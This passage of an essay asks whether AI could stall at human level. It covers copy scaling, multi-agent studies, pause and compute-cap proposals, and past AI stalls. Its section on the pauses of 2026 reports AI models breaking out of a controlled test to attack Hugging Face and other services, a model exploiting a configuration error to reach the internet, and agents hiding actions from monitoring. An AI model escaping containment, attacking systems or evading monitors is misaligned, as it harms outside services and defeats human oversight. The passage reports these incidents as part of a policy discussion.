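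Lawrence argues that this limits intelligence itself, since nobody can plan well for a future they cannot predict. Sotala agrees that no AI could make a single plan that covers every possibility, but replies that experts don't work that way. A chess master cannot calculate a win from the first move, but still beats a novice by responding better as the game develops.

Neither kind of limit has any particular connection to human ability. For example, chaos prevents anyone from predicting the weather much more than two weeks ahead. Computers get useful results about a week ahead, while an experienced farmer who studies the sky might manage a day. A limit falls at human level only if people have already reached it, which happens mostly when a task is very easy or when nobody can do it at all.

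Poor human performance can therefore be hard to interpret. Sotala cites a 1992 study by James Shanteau that lists weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants among the professions where experts perform well, and court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those where they perform badly. Experts in the second group may do badly because their subject is unpredictable, which would leave little headroom. Or they may seldom find out whether they were right, in which case there may be plenty of headroom, but the grading problem would make it hard for AI to use.

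### Ability and its effects

Even if AI's ability keeps rising, its effects on the world may not. Kelly uses "thinkism" for the belief that more intelligence is enough for progress. Physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation based on his work with Kapoor, Narayanan distinguishes three stages: inventing a method, building products that use it, and the slower process in which people adopt those products and adapt to them. Each stage can hold back the next.

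He and Kapoor also think that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, and that people who use AI share in whatever AI can do. On this view, AI alone is never more intelligent than people with AI. That is true almost by definition, but it shows little about how much the people contribute. Genewein and colleagues considered calling a system superintelligent once adding a large group of people no longer improved its results, which could happen even if those people kept all their tools.

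Limits on what AI's abilities can achieve would not stop those abilities from improving. Chess engines kept improving for decades after they had beaten every champion, although this changed little outside chess. In the persuasion experiments, AI was clearly better than the debaters, but most of its effect was gone within a year.

A small gain in ability can also have large effects when people compete. Someone who wins 55% of even-money bets does only slightly better than chance, but can expect to gain about $100,000 over a thousand bets of $1,000 each, mostly from people who are almost as good.

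## What changes if ability stops rising but copies and speed do not

If every barrier to better individual systems held, and the best AI stayed at the level of a good human professional for ten years, developers could still make each system faster and run many more copies. The effect would depend on how much a large number of fast but ordinary minds can achieve.

### Faster minds and more of them

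Bostrom's *Superintelligence* names two kinds of superintelligence that don't require any individual mind to be cleverer than a person. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, only much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do the thinking for a four-year doctorate in about three and a half hours. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation.

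According to Genewein and colleagues, digital systems have several advantages that grow with computing power. They can take in information faster, think faster, hold more in memory and move to better hardware. Developers can also copy a system exactly, including everything it has learned since its training. A hospital has to spend years training each surgeon, but a company that has taught one copy of an AI system its procedures can have a thousand trained copies the same afternoon, and can switch them off when the work runs out.

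Copies can also share experience. If they all run the same model, developers can average the adjustments from each copy's training, so every copy learns from what the others do. This has limits, because a record of somebody else's decisions may not contain enough information to teach a system how to make good ones.

Some of these advantages make a plateau hard to define. A lawyer who remembers every past case is a better lawyer, even if her reasoning hasn't improved. In the persuasion experiments, AI beat champion debaters mainly by writing more in the same time. So if AI's reasoning stopped improving, its results could still improve wherever speed or memory matters.

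### How many copies

If the cost of running a fixed system keeps falling fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same budget will pay for four times as many copies after one year, 16 times as many after two and 1,024 times as many after five. A firm that can afford ten AI accountants today could afford more than 10,000 five years later.

They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization". AI companies would turn the mental work that today's systems can do into a cheap, standard product available from many suppliers, much as factories did with cloth. They stress that this could happen even if the best systems stopped improving.

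MacAskill and Moorhouse give a much higher estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think that on current trends the "AI population", the number of copies the world can run at a given level of ability, could grow about 25-fold a year.

| | Genewein and colleagues | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the cost of the same work | 4-fold | 10-fold |
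| Yearly growth in computing power for running AI | None (fixed budget) | 2.5-fold |
| Increase in copies after one year | 4-fold | 25-fold |
| Increase in copies after five years | 1,024-fold | About 10 million-fold |

The lower estimate measures what a fixed budget buys, while the higher one also counts the chips that companies add each year.

They also differ on how fast running costs fall. MacAskill and Moorhouse base their estimate on prices. OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. But competition also lowers prices, and part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, which the 2.5-fold growth in computing power already reflects. If cheaper chips account for a factor of 1.5, counting them only once lowers the 25-fold growth to about 17-fold.

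A footnote in the same paper implies an even lower figure. By one calculation, halving the cost of running a language model takes four times as much effective training compute. Tenfold yearly growth in effective training compute would then make the model only about 3.2 times cheaper to run, and the AI population would grow about eightfold a year. Even at that rate, it would grow more than 30,000-fold in five years.

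All these figures assume that whatever stopped ability from rising does not also limit efficiency gains. This is reasonable if the cause is the grading problem or the abstraction barrier, since engineers could still make an existing system cheaper to run. If researchers have instead run out of better algorithms, only the chips would keep improving, and at 1.5-fold a year the same budget would run just 7.6 times as many copies after five years.

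### Amdahl's law

More workers can speed up a job only where they can share the work. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described this limit for computers with many processors. If a share p of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest cannot, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If nine-tenths of the job can be divided among copies, ten copies do the job 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred copies 9.2 times as fast, and 1,024 copies 9.9 times as fast. No number of copies can do it more than ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth still takes the same amount of time.

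Running copies faster can speed up some work that can't be divided among more copies. Suppose a 100-hour chemistry project consists of 60 hours of reading papers, 30 hours of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before, and 10 hours of waiting for a reaction to finish. A thousand copies could split the reading and finish it in about four minutes, but the project would still take 40 hours. A single copy that reads and reasons ten times as fast would need 19 hours. A thousand of these faster copies would need about 13 hours, including the 10 spent waiting for the reaction.

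However, Amdahl's law is about the time one job takes. A tax office with a million returns to check has a million separate jobs, so a thousand copies could check them nearly a thousand times as fast as one. Much office work also consists of separate jobs, so total output could rise almost in proportion to the number of copies, even if the largest single projects became only a few times faster.

### Why a thousand copies may think like one

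Extra copies also help only if some of them can do the work. If each copy independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, 1,024 copies would together have a 64% chance of solving it, provided that somebody could recognise the right answer. But a system that solves one in a thousand problems might solve the same one every time and never solve the other 999, in which case 1,024 copies would solve no more problems than one copy.

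Identical copies have had the same training, so they tend to share blind spots. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how far this reduces the value of a group. The title refers to a French engineer who found that people contribute less each as their group grows. The effective size of a group of N agents is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ measures how closely the agents' answers agree. At ρ = 0, every agent counts in full. At ρ = 0.5, even a million agents count as only two.

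The study tested groups of up to 30 agents, mostly small open models, on two sets of multiple-choice questions and one set of mathematical word problems. The agents answered, read each other's answers and revised their own. Thirty of them counted as about 1.2 independent agents on the multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on the word problems. When each agent reviewed only its own earlier answer, 30 agents counted as about six on the word problems. Discussion made the agents more alike but no more accurate than reviewing their own answers did, since accuracy rose from 10% to between 26% and 28% either way.

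Thirty agents that all know the right answer also count as one by this measure, so agreement is not always a fault. But the groups were wrong about three-quarters of the time on the word problems, so much of what they agreed on was false.

Mixing models from three developers helped somewhat. On the word problems, a debating group of any size could count for at most 1.8 agents without mixing and 2.9 with it. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) likewise found that a mixed group's range of estimates contained the true answer in all six tasks, compared with three or four for single-model groups. Six tasks is a very small sample, though, and a mixed group may succeed partly because its range is wider. During a plateau, the world might have billions of copies but only a handful of different leading models.

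The level at which ability stopped rising would also matter. A thousand median adults with no training in mathematics would probably not prove a new theorem together, even with unlimited time to talk. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on each move, with suggestions from four world-class players. Voting may be a poor way to organise a chess team, and one game proves little, but the game shows how hard it can be to replace one very good mind with many weaker ones.

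### Experiments with groups of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most systematic comparison. Researchers from Google and MIT gave six kinds of task to single agents and to small groups organised in four ways: with a coordinator, with agents talking among themselves, with both, or with agents working alone and pooling their results. The table shows how the groups' average scores compared with a single agent's.

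| Task | Best type of group | Worst type of group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

Over all tasks and types of group, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis divides well, because one agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order, but the groups still split the work. One agent looked up a recipe that the game supplies instantly, and another checked an inventory that every agent could already see. Groups also tended to lose their advantage on tasks that a single agent completed more than about 45% of the time.

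These results are weaker evidence against large groups than they look. Kim and colleagues gave each group the same total computing budget as the single agent, so every message between agents left less computing for thinking. That is the right test for someone with a fixed budget, but in the copy-growth example each added copy brings its own computing power. The experiment also stopped at four agents, and its best models, such as GPT-5, are now more than a year old.

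Experiments with larger groups have had mixed results. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance tends to rise with the number of agents up to a point and then fall. On logical reasoning, where an inconsistent remark can derail an argument, the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B dropped by about 27% between one agent and eight. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) reports that gains levelled off in MacNet, an earlier system that coordinated more than a thousand agents.

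Part of the difficulty is that the number of messages grows much faster than the group. If every agent sends one message to every other, four agents exchange 12 messages, 16 exchange 240, and 1,024 exchange more than a million. *s3* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) also calculates how errors build up when one agent needs a piece of information from each of the others. If each transfer succeeds 95% of the time, the agent gets everything it needs 86% of the time in a group of four, 46% in a group of 16 and less than 1% in a group of 100.

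Human organisations deal with this through departments and managers. Genewein and colleagues think AI groups might need fewer layers of management, because an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee at once.

Agents can also learn to cooperate. Jha and colleagues trained groups of four very small models by rewarding the whole team when any member succeeded. Nobody assigned roles or told the agents when to communicate. In one task, each agent held a private number and the group had to produce the complete list. Groups of eight, twice the size used in training, solved more than 25 times as many of these problems as the best alternative method. In another task, agents searching for a maze's exit told each other where they had been, which cut repeated searching by nearly half and helped them beat the same number of independent agents by up to 9.4 percentage points. Training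 therefore seems able to improve cooperation even if each agent gets no better at working alone, although these tasks were very simple and the groups had at most 16 members.

### A swarm that beat its members

The best evidence that a group of current systems can do what its members can't do alone comes from physics. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used groups of up to 48 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 to search for theoretical materials in which an exotic state of electrons would be more stable. Physicists measure this stability by an energy gap, and a larger gap lets the state survive at higher temperatures. The agents shared ideas and results on a message board, and a separate program checked each candidate with an established numerical method.

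Starting from two known models of such materials, the best groups raised the gap 10.8-fold on the first and 16.3-fold on the second. Six agents working alone on the first model raised it between 1.1-fold and 3.2-fold. On the second, three of six agents working alone found nothing that passed the checks, and the best of the others raised it 11.5-fold.

Zhang and colleagues traced how a group of 18 reached its best result on the first model. One agent raised the gap 1.3-fold by adjusting one kind of term in the equations. Another reached 2.4-fold with a different kind. A third combined useful terms that six agents had found, then refined the combination to reach nearly 10.6-fold. Isolated agents almost never adjusted both kinds of term together, while the group did so in 45% of its attempts.

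The group's 18 agents tried 38 different strategies in the first two hours, or about two each, while two isolated agents tried six, or three each. The group was therefore no more inventive per member, and its advantage was that every agent could build on what the others had found. This also suggests why copies that give identical answers to exam questions can still be useful together. On a long, open-ended search, they diverge as each follows its own path.

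The comparison is weaker because the group as a whole used far more computing power than an isolated agent, even though each member used less. There were also only six isolated agents to compare with 18 or 48, though even the best of the six was far behind on the first model. And the group had a reliable checker, which most work lacks.

### When the collective would level off as well

People form companies and universities because groups can do things that no member could do alone. Much of that advantage comes from specialists who have spent years learning different things. Genewein and colleagues observe that the specialists in today's AI groups are often the same general system with different instructions, so the groups gain mostly from working in parallel. But a developer could train one copy on extensive simulated experience in a narrow field and then duplicate it as often as needed.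 The members of a group could then differ much more than they do now, even if none was better than a human specialist.

They find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than today's, would not be superintelligent collectively. This seems too confident for work that nobody can divide or check, where all the copies could repeat the same mistake. The claim is much more plausible for mathematics and programming, and companies already use AI in this way. According to Jha and colleagues, tens of thousands of agents worked on the recent Navier–Stokes proof.

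AI's collective ability would therefore keep rising after individual ability levelled off, unless growth in running capacity stopped too. That would require running costs to stop falling and companies to stop adding chips. Even then, collective ability could keep rising for a while as people found better ways to organise the copies they had. For the same reason, a rule that limited the ability of each system, but not the number or speed of copies, would leave much of AI's growth untouched.

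## Stopping at human level on purpose

People could also keep AI near human level on purpose. Shortages of data, chips or ideas stop progress wherever they happen to take hold, but governments and companies can choose where to stop. They have a reason to choose human level, because they would struggle to check what more capable AI does. A ban on training more capable systems would cover larger models, new training methods and research done by AI. Progress could therefore stop at human level without separate obstacles happening to block each of these routes there, as long as people imposed the ban at that level and kept it in force for years.

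A ban is also easier to undo than the other barriers, such as a shortage of chips, because it works only while somebody enforces it.

### What the proposals would stop

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to stop developers from building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the best people. Developers could still build systems that lack one of these properties, such as a superhuman program that only designs drugs, or a general assistant that acts only under supervision.

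Aguirre would cap the computation developers use to train and run AI, to keep systems from becoming too capable or too fast. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, and he thinks they could build in security features that enforce the caps. Developers of systems with all three properties would also be strictly liable, so victims would not have to prove negligence. His plan comes closest to stopping AI at human level, though only for general, autonomous systems.

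MIRI wants governments to halt AI development. Its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively soon. A halt would freeze AI's abilities wherever they were at the time. If it came today, AI would remain better than most mathematicians at proving theorems but worse than competent freelancers at many ordinary projects.

Most of the proposals made in 2026 would slow AI down instead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of ability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November he proposed US legislation with two kinds of brake:

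- Regulators could block the training or release of a model that passes a threshold of ability without matching improvements in safety.
- Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work.

The first brake could in principle hold ability at a chosen level, if the regulator were never satisfied and so let no one past the threshold. But Amodei suggests no values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The second brake would limit how fast AI can improve AI.

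On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. Such a limit would be above human level and keep moving, so it would not hold AI at human level unless society decided it wanted no superhuman AI at all.

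### What a stop would have to cover

A stop has to include every developer that could build the forbidden system. If the leading companies stop and the next developer is a year behind, that developer will catch up in about a year and can then pass them. A developer that cannot catch up on its own might steal a leading model instead.

A stop must also account for improving algorithms. Many proposals start by capping computing power because it is easier to measure than ability, but ability can still rise under a fixed cap. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer that always trains at the cap has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times the effective compute after three years. To keep effective compute constant, the regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year.

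The table starts from a cap of 10²⁶ operations, about what developers used for the largest models in early 2025. The slowest rate is the earlier estimate for small models, and the fastest is the highest estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute after three years at a fixed cap | Cap that would keep it level |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.4 times | 3.0 × 10²⁵ operations |
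| 3-fold | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations |
| 6-fold | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²³ operations |

The slowest rate may be the most realistic under a cap, since models could not keep growing. Effective compute would grow faster under a cap on the number of chips or on spending than under a cap on operations, because hardware would improve as well as algorithms. If hardware improved 1.5-fold a year and algorithms threefold, effective compute would grow about 91-fold in three years.

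A falling cap also becomes harder to enforce. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can do. A run of 10²⁶ operations then needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days, and a data centre that size is hard to hide. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, about 1,100 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time after three years, and a single chip could do it in seven weeks after ten years. Nobody knows whether algorithms could improve that much, but a stop meant to last decades would have to allow for that possibility.

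The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes rules that Anthropic proposed for large developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Anthropic, too, thinks dangerous models will probably need less and less computation, so it wants regulators to review that threshold every year and eventually replace it with one based on ability.

Thresholds based on ability avoid the arithmetic but depend on good tests. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. A model's perplexity is e^L, where L is its average penalty for wrong predictions. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts the next token as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones, so lower is better.

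Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it measures how well a model predicts mostly human-written text. A rule based on prediction alone could therefore miss a system that had surpassed people by learning in some other way, as AlphaGo Zero did. Powerful models may evade other kinds of evaluation, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports in its account of Amodei's proposals.

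If a stop covers only training, people can still run more copies of existing systems as running costs fall. Aguirre's cap on the computation used to run AI addresses this, but it would have to apply to the total as well as to each system. Regulators would also have to keep lowering it, for the same reason they would have to keep lowering the training cap.

### Whether people should stop it

The main argument for restraint is that people could resume development after a pause, but might be unable to recover from losing control of AI. Amodei, who opposes a halt, wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say that people might lose control even of a system designed to do what they intend, if it far exceeded their understanding. Aguirre adds that good design would not remove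 other dangers, such as the concentration of power in the few companies that own the systems.

The first drawback of stopping is that people would lose some benefits of AI or wait longer for them. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that was cured a few years later. If he is right, people would die because of a delay. How many would die depends on whether the cures require AI above human level. Large numbers of fast systems at the level of good researchers might find many of the cures, and a stop that limited only the ability of AI systems would allow them to keep running.

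The second objection is that rivals would continue. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. In an older post, *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail because superintelligence gets cheaper to build every year. The compute-cap calculation supports their second point.

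A temporary stop could also make the next step more dangerous. If research on algorithms continued for three years under a fixed cap like the one described above, but developers were barred from using the results, the first run after the stop could have 27 times the effective compute of the last run before it. Developers would have had no chance to test the systems in between. A stop avoids this only if it also slows research, or if regulators lift it in small steps.

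In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project accepts that competition is a serious problem. He still wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

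Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland thinks this will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down in the United States alone would not be enough. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his view more than he argues for it. Nobody has good evidence on how long the work will take. Pacing by the leading companies might be enough if it takes a year or two, but ten years would require an agreement that includes China.

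### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for some work, including runs that could execute code.

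OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives a second reason for the pause, early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand monitoring. Smaller runs resumed first, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported on 26 August that the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that run restarted on 28 August.

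In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped using them internally. Both resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training now runs without internet access. During the pause OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws.

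OpenAI says it fixed these flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from data, from November to January, although no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its safety and security by January. The company has moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Smaller-scale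 research continues and will make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones. Amodei calls this a first small step, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that over six generations of models, waits of 14 days would add 84 days in total, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add between a year and a year and a half. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and thinks Amodei's offer amounts to slowing to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

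The companies made these pauses to improve security, monitoring and safety, and they planned to continue once they had done so. None of the pauses set a level of ability that AI should not exceed. The delays were also short compared with the pace of progress. At tenfold annual growth, effective compute rises by about 7% in 11 days and 30% in six weeks, and much of that growth comes from new chips and better algorithms, which a pause in training does not stop. Still, OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and it gives this as a reason for standards that would bind its rivals too.

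### What governments have done

The boldest measure before a legislature is a US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill would limit AI's ability only at a level far above human, so AI could still pass the best human experts and keep improving until it met the bill's definition of superintelligence.

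The White House has preferred voluntary measures. Its Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September, encourages outside checks on developers but has no legal force. That month, the White House also agreed with China to set up a hotline for AI incidents. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' meeting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei welcomes the hotline and wants the United States to keep its controls on exports to China. Those controls may widen the American lead and so give American companies more time to be careful, but they do not limit how capable American systems become.

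As of early December 2026, no major government appears to have a law in force that limits AI to a particular level of ability. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, but it does not forbid training them.

### Technologies that states have restrained

States have restrained dangerous technologies before. Aguirre's examples include nuclear weapons, space weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many more could build them. Making a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which countries produce in large facilities that inspectors can visit. Governments could monitor AI development in a similar way by tracking advanced chips, because few companies can make them and the largest data centres are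 easy to see.

But that treaty mainly limits who has nuclear weapons, and the countries that already had them went on improving them. A closer parallel to a compute cap is the 1972 agreement that froze the number of US and Soviet long-range missile launchers. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Both sides added more, and their arsenals grew while the launcher limits held. Better algorithms would similarly let AI keep improving under a fixed limit on computation.

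Research is harder to inspect than missiles. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a very large programme to develop them. For years, other countries could not confirm that it existed. A small team working on better training methods would be even easier to hide, and once it succeeded, it could copy the result with very little effort.

The comparison also fails because few people could profit from a nuclear weapon or a genetically altered child, so governments gave up little when they banned them. AI companies already earn tens of billions of dollars a year from the systems that a stop would limit, and armies want those systems too. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Negotiators then could count missiles from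 satellites, and bomb materials were not getting several times cheaper to make every year.

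## Past stalls in AI and what ended them

AI has stalled several times without anyone ordering it to stop. The table compares five of the best-known cases.

| Stall | Length | Ability compared with people | What blocked progress | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding collapse of the 1970s | About 6 years, from 1974 | Far below the median person at nearly everything | Methods that failed on larger problems, slow computers, lost funding | Expert systems and new government programmes |
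| Funding collapse of the late 1980s | 6 years or more, from 1987 | Level with specialists on a few narrow tasks | Knowledge that people had to write down by hand | Methods that learn from data, run on faster computers |
| Speech recognition | About 10 years, from 2000 | Several times as many errors as professional transcribers | A statistical method that had nearly stopped improving | Deep neural networks |
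| Self-driving cars | 3 to 7 years, from 2017 | Close to the average driver in ordinary traffic, worse in rare situations | Dangerous situations that seldom occur | Many more miles of driving and better learning methods |
| Pre-training at OpenAI | 2 to 3 years, from 2023 | Above experts on some tasks, below the median person on others | Trouble scaling up | Reasoning models, then better pre-training |

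### Two collapses in funding

Early AI programs mostly worked by search, trying combinations of steps until one succeeded. If each step offers ten choices, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible sequences and a ten-step problem has ten billion. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill made this "combinatorial explosion" a central criticism in a report for Britain's Science Research Council, and British AI lost most of its public funding. The US military's research agency cut its support for AI at about the same time.

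Funding returned around 1980 with expert systems, which programmers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as rules. Some of these systems did very well. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu et al., 1979), outside experts judged treatments for meningitis. They found 65% of the program MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for Stanford's infectious disease specialists.

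Expert systems contained only what experts could put into words. They failed on cases their rules didn't cover, and companies had to keep paying people to update the rules. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed, and the US military soon cut its AI funding again.

Expert systems are the closest thing in AI's history to the imitation ceiling. They took their knowledge from specialists, reached roughly the specialists' level on narrow tasks, and had no way to go much further. Researchers got past this limit with methods that learn from data.

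A collapse in funding does not always stop progress, though. Chess programs gained about 58 rating points a year between 1984 and 2006, including during the second collapse.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognisers improved quickly in the 1990s, but their error rates on recorded telephone conversations hardly changed for most of the 2000s. In 2011, Seide, Li and Yu replaced one part of a standard recogniser with a deep neural network, which cut the share of words it got wrong on a common test from 27.4% to 18.5% (*Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*). In 2016, Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that their system and professional transcribers both got about 5.9% of words wrong.

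The stall therefore happened well below human level, and a new method then brought speech recognisers to the level of a professional transcriber in about five years. Progress after that is harder to judge. A team at IBM soon found that very careful transcribers had an error rate of only 5.1%, so the human standard had been set too low.

The test also has a limit, because its answer key consists of transcripts written by people, who sometimes mishear words. If 4% of the words in the key are wrong, a flawless recogniser will appear to make about 4% errors and will look hardly better than a careful person. Any test that relies on human answers can produce an apparent plateau at human level for the same reason.

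### Self-driving cars

In October 2016 Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but none did. In late 2017 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, ran some cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat, but only in part of suburban Phoenix. In California that year, its test drivers took over about once every 5,600 miles. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. Ford and Volkswagen closed theirs in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi service in 2024.

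Self-driving cars could already handle ordinary traffic. But American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so a car that crashed every 50,000 miles would seem perfect on almost any test drive and still crash ten times as often as the average driver. To close that gap, engineers had to find and fix mistakes that each took tens of thousands of miles to appear.

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. By the start of 2026, it had published safety data covering 127 million driverless miles. By its own analysis, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average drivers would have had on comparable roads. That is too few miles to compare deaths, since only about 1.3 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven.

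The average driver is also a lower standard than a sober, careful one, and Waymo's cars run only in areas the company has prepared. Still, AI spent longer close to the ability of an ordinary person in driving than in any other case. The best cars kept improving throughout, so this looks like a slow crossing of the human range.

### The pre-training slowdown

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Days later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Many people concluded that AI progress had stalled.

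Outsiders could not check this until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of 13 models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). A model with loss L typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−L). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, so that probability rose from 37% to 40%. OpenAI's newest models have losses below 0.8, a probability of more than 45%.

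*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Another improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the slower rate and six months at the faster one.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the figures as confirming that pre-training never plateaued and only became boring while attention went to reinforcement learning. That is true of the period as a whole, but 0.022 a year is close to a stall. The 2024 reports seem to have been largely right about OpenAI's pre-training. They were wrong that the slowdown was a lasting limit.

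The acceleration may have a mundane explanation. Forum user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and could apply two years of research and unused computing power at once. OpenAI similarly credits the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computation, and only partly to automation. It is also unclear how general the improvement is, because OpenAI measured the losses on its own code. A model trained on more code would do better on this test without improving equally on other text.

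Models kept improving overall while progress in pre-training was very slow. OpenAI had released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, two months before the reports that pre-training had hit a wall, and training with verifiable rewards drove much of the progress that followed. This is good evidence that one route to progress can replace another, at least for a couple of years.

It doesn't show that the routes are independent. Raschka points out that pre-training gives a model its knowledge and later training helps the model use it. Pachocki says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

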